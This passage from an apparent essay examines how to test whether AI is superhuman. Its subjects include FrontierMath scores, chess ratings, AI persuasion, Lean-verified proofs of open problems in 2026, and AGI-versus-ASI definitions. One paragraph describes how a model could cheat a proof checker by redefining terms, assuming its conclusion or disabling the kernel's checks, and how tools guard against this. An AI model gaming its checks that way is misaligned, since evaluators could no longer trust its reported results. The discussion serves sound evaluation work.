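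Beating everyone in a human baseline doesn't show that a system can beat everyone alive, because the best person in a sample is rarely close to the best in the world. If 1,000 randomly chosen adults take a test, we would expect about one adult in a thousand, or more than five million people worldwide, to do better than all of them. Testing champions instead works only for skills where people have already searched for the best, as they have in chess. Nobody knows who is best at planning a house move or calming an angry customer.

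A test with an answer key can also only include questions that somebody can answer, so an AI system may eventually solve all of them. FrontierMath Tier 4, from Epoch AI, shows how quickly this can happen. Mathematicians wrote its problems as small research projects, each with an answer that a program could check. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% of 50 problems when the test launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

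Epoch had to correct the set because it found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, including the easier tiers. The correction explains little of the rise in scores. If Tier 4 had the same share of faulty problems, and the launch model's correct answers were all on sound ones, the model would still have scored only about 9% on the sound problems. But the errors show how unreliable answer keys become for problems this hard. When a system's answer differs from the key, the tester has to work out which is wrong, and until then a correct answer is marked wrong.

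No single mathematician could solve most of Tier 4, so Astra probably beats every individual on it. But the test can't show that Astra beats organised humanity, because a group of mathematicians supplied the answers.

Expert judges can replace an answer key for a while. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes First Proof, a project in which 30 referees marked 39 AI submissions on ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but never published. The organisers have to repeat this considerable work for every new system, and they need to find referees who can follow the argument.

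Many scales simply stop at human level. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, rates systems on ten dimensions, such as planning and memory, with the formula

score = (r − L) / (U − L), limited to between 0 and 1

Here r is the raw result, L is a baseline, and U is a target such as the performance of an expert team. A system slightly better than the team and one a thousand times better both score 1. Chojecki addresses superintelligence another way, by proving that a less advanced agent eventually reaches it if it improves itself fast enough. A tester would still have to show that a real system meets the proof's conditions. If she measured its improvement with scores that stop at 1, the system would seem to stop improving once it matched the expert team.

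### Contests

A contest needs no answer key, and the referee doesn't have to play as well as the players. Chess ratings also have no maximum. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a draw worth half a point. A lead of 400 points means an expected score of 91%, and a lead of 800 means 99%. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is the highest any person has reached, while the best programs have ratings above 3500 on lists where programs play each other. Those lists aren't tied closely to human ratings, so the gap is only approximate, but if it were 700 points, Carlsen at his best would take fewer than two points from a hundred games. Ratings can therefore measure "far better than the best", although someone still has to decide how many points count as far.

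Short matches are weaker evidence of superior skill than people tend to think. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go in 2016, but if the two had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have had a 19% chance of winning at least four of the five games. A later version played 60 online games against professionals without a loss, which was much stronger evidence.

A system with a very high rating can still lose to weaker players. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any professional. He surrounded its stones in a pattern that another program had found by searching for weaknesses, and KataGo failed to detect the danger. A rating averages over the opponents a system has played, perhaps none of whom knew about its blind spot.

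Contests also work for some skills outside games. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The audience needs no expertise, because persuasion is measured by whether people changed their minds or gave money. The canvassing result also measures the size of the gap, which Bostrom's definition requires. But debate champions and canvassers may not be the most persuasive people alive, so these results don't quite prove Level 5, even for persuasion.

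The result is a problem for any test with human judges, because a system that persuades better than a champion debater may get high marks for a wrong answer, especially from a judge who can't check the answer herself.

### Hard to find, easy to check

People can check some intellectual work that they couldn't produce themselves, and mathematics is the best example. In the programming language Lean, people or AI models can write out a proof in so much detail that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. The kernel can do this even when the proof comes from a system far cleverer than any mathematician.

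Checking proofs by computer requires protection against cheating. A model could redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, add the conclusion as an assumption, or switch off the kernel's checks. Adamczewski and Bloom use a program called Comparator. It compiles the proof in isolation, compares the statement and every definition it depends on with a trusted copy, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel.

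Other tests require an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy for a program to check. Most open problems don't have this form, because they require a proof of a general statement. The checking programs are also hard to write. One such test, FrontierMath: Open Problems, removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs would have missed correct solutions. It also estimates that 10% to 40% of its problems have no solution of the required kind. A test in Lean avoids this last difficulty, because a model can also succeed by proving that a conjecture is false.

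A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the real problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026), since Lean can do neither. Someone should also check that nobody had already solved the problem. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had only found existing solutions in the literature.

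### Sixty-eight open problems

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, had criticised people for using them to measure AI. Many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, he chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026, taking only those whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

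A model gets one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no internet access, though it has an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It must submit a proof or disproof in Lean. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Astra also solved a third problem in that run, but the testers later excluded the solution because of its cost. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the testers had tracked its spending using GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, and when they recalculated every bill, the excluded solution came to $405.

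They also made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts Astra solved five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, is about sets of positive whole numbers in which every choice of numbers has a different total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} is an example. It allows 16 choices, counting the empty one, and its largest number, 8, is half of 16. Mathematicians had found larger sets in which the largest number is only about 22% of the number of choices. Erdős asked whether there is some fixed fraction above zero that this share can never go below. Astra proved that the share can be as small as anyone likes if the set is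 big enough.

Astra's successes were uneven even within this narrow area. It solved problem 74 on every attempt, but 172 repeated attempts at 56 of the other conjectures all failed. The five solutions cost more than $220,000 in computing, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. The score may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then exhaust its budget while translating it into Lean.

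By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That is 25% of a list Bloom had selected for difficulty two months earlier, but the figure isn't comparable with Astra's official 3% because OpenAI didn't follow the test's limits.

A system can solve some of these problems without being better than all of humanity at mathematics. Humanity's score was zero because Bloom included only problems that people had failed to solve. Suppose people can solve 90 of 100 problems and a weaker system can solve 50, and whether the system can solve a problem doesn't depend on whether people can. The system will solve about five of the ten problems that people can't, so it would outscore humanity on a test made up of only those ten.

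Solving open problems shows that a system can contribute something people hadn't managed, but not that it is better than people overall. A fairer test would also include problems that people have solved but the system has never seen. First Proof did this, and three of its ten problems went unsolved by all four AI systems its organisers ran.

### Navier–Stokes and what followed

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced its internal model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The problem is whether a smooth flow of fluid can break down, with its speed growing without limit. The Brighter Side's *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* explains that OpenAI's proof starts with a fluid at rest, which a smooth outside force pushes into an ever tighter and faster vortex. The official problem has four versions,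 and the proof would settle the two that allow an outside force.

The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI used up to 10,000 agents at once for about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars. That is at most 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 working years if an agent-hour equals a person-hour. It would therefore be fairer to compare the system with the whole field than with one mathematician. The field was also close to an answer. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes the mathematician Martin Hairer as saying that everyone expected this problem to be solved next. OpenAI had the model try all six unsolved prize problems and announced a solution to only one.

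Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before it was public, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. An open problem has no published solution for a model to memorise, but unpublished ideas can still get into the model's training data.

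In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same model, in 372 groups of related results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems. If each group roughly matches one problem, the success rate was about 9% before excluding incorrect results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error in one also invalidated the other two. OpenAI revised 14 more.

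About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the rest to be right or fixable but some to contain serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

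On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found it with the company's Claude model. The proof's Lean code runs to 17 million lines, which nobody could read in full. The next day *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved that exact statement, and several independent programs checked the proof.

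This is how the main claims stood in December 2026:

| Claim | Computer check | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI) | OpenAI published a Lean proof | Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed it correct; no prize decision |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | Lean proofs for about 42% of main results | Three withdrawn, 14 revised soon after release; experts still reviewing the rest |
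| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge) | Incomplete in late November, because the authors hadn't released part of the evidence | No outside check reported by then |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude) | Certified by the Lean and Mathlib communities | Nobody fully understands it yet; no prize decision |

The Clay Institute's rules require publication in a suitable journal, followed by at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance by mathematicians, according to Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller*. The full verdict will therefore take years, even though a computer can check a proof in a day. Alpöge's experience suggests why. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he chose the approach, that Claude then "far outpaced" him, and that he warned that his summary of Claude's parts might make no sense.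 Experts can now be sure that a result is true without being able to judge how good the idea behind it is.

That proof is also awkward evidence for superintelligence because a mathematician steered the work. It shows what the mathematician and the model could do together, but not what the model could have done alone.

### Letting the world mark the answer

Most work can't be checked with a proof assistant like Lean. But people can see that patients recovered without understanding why a drug works, or that a forecaster's predictions came true without understanding how she made them. Tests based on outcomes could in principle apply to medicine, engineering, business and politics.

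They are slow, though, and luck can be mistaken for skill. If 1,000 people guess ten times whether a share price will rise or fall, about one of them will probably be right every time. Outcomes also depend on how much money and freedom people give the system. And some outcomes are unpredictable for everyone. Even the best possible forecaster of coin tosses is right only half the time, so a superintelligence might do no better than a good human forecaster on some questions.

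### Superhuman at what?

None of the mathematical results shows that a system is superhuman at anything outside mathematics. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but couldn't play draughts. Astra is far more general, but its abilities still seem uneven. Even within mathematics, these tests measure only part of a mathematician's work. Adamczewski and Bloom note that finding the right question is often harder than answering it, and every problem on their list came from a person.

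Mathematics is also unusual because proofs can be checked automatically, which makes it possible both to test and to train a model above human level. Developers can let a model try millions of proofs and reward the ones that pass. There is no such checker for a diplomat's judgement or a good novel. The first clear evidence of superhuman ability was therefore likely to come from fields like mathematics, and it is a poor guide to what the same system can do elsewhere. A system could also be better than everyone at diplomacy for some time before anyone could prove it.

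### ASI before AGI

The line between AGI and ASI is blurred, like the line below AGI, because "far better" and "practically every field" have no exact limits. "Better than every individual" can also be hard to test, though it looks sharper because there is a best person to beat. In chess, the question took about ten years to settle. A computer first won a tournament game against a reigning champion in 1996 and a match in 1997, but in 2002 the champion Vladimir Kramnik drew a match with a leading program. He lost his next match against a program in 2006, and by then few people doubted that the machines were better.

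Across many fields, uneven progress can make the two stages overlap or even change places. Suppose a system reaches these levels in the following years:

| Field | Matches a typical adult | Beats every person |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Year 1 | Year 4 |
| Programming | Year 2 | Year 5 |
| Persuasion | Year 3 | Year 6 |
| Office work | Year 5 | Year 8 |
| Remembering things for weeks | Year 9 | Year 12 |

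If AGI and ASI each require success in most fields, AGI arrives in year 3 and ASI in year 6. If both require success in every field, they arrive in years 9 and 12. AGI comes first either way, because a system that beats everyone also beats a typical adult. But people often define one strictly and the other loosely. Someone who requires AGI to match people at everything, but ASI to beat them only at most things, would conclude that ASI arrived three years before AGI.

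Under the strict definition of AGI, the system would already beat every person in four of the five fields on the day it qualified, so it wouldn't resemble a typical adult. This overlap happens whenever the first field goes from typical to unbeatable before the last field reaches human level. If all five fields had reached human level within a year of each other, the system would have been roughly human in everything for about two years.

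Differing definitions can cause the same confusion even when a system's abilities are not jagged. Keep the Future Human defines "full" AGI as matching or beating top experts at essentially every mental task, and notes that no human can do this. A system that was slightly better than the best person at every such task would be AGI by that definition and ASI on the scale of Morris and colleagues.
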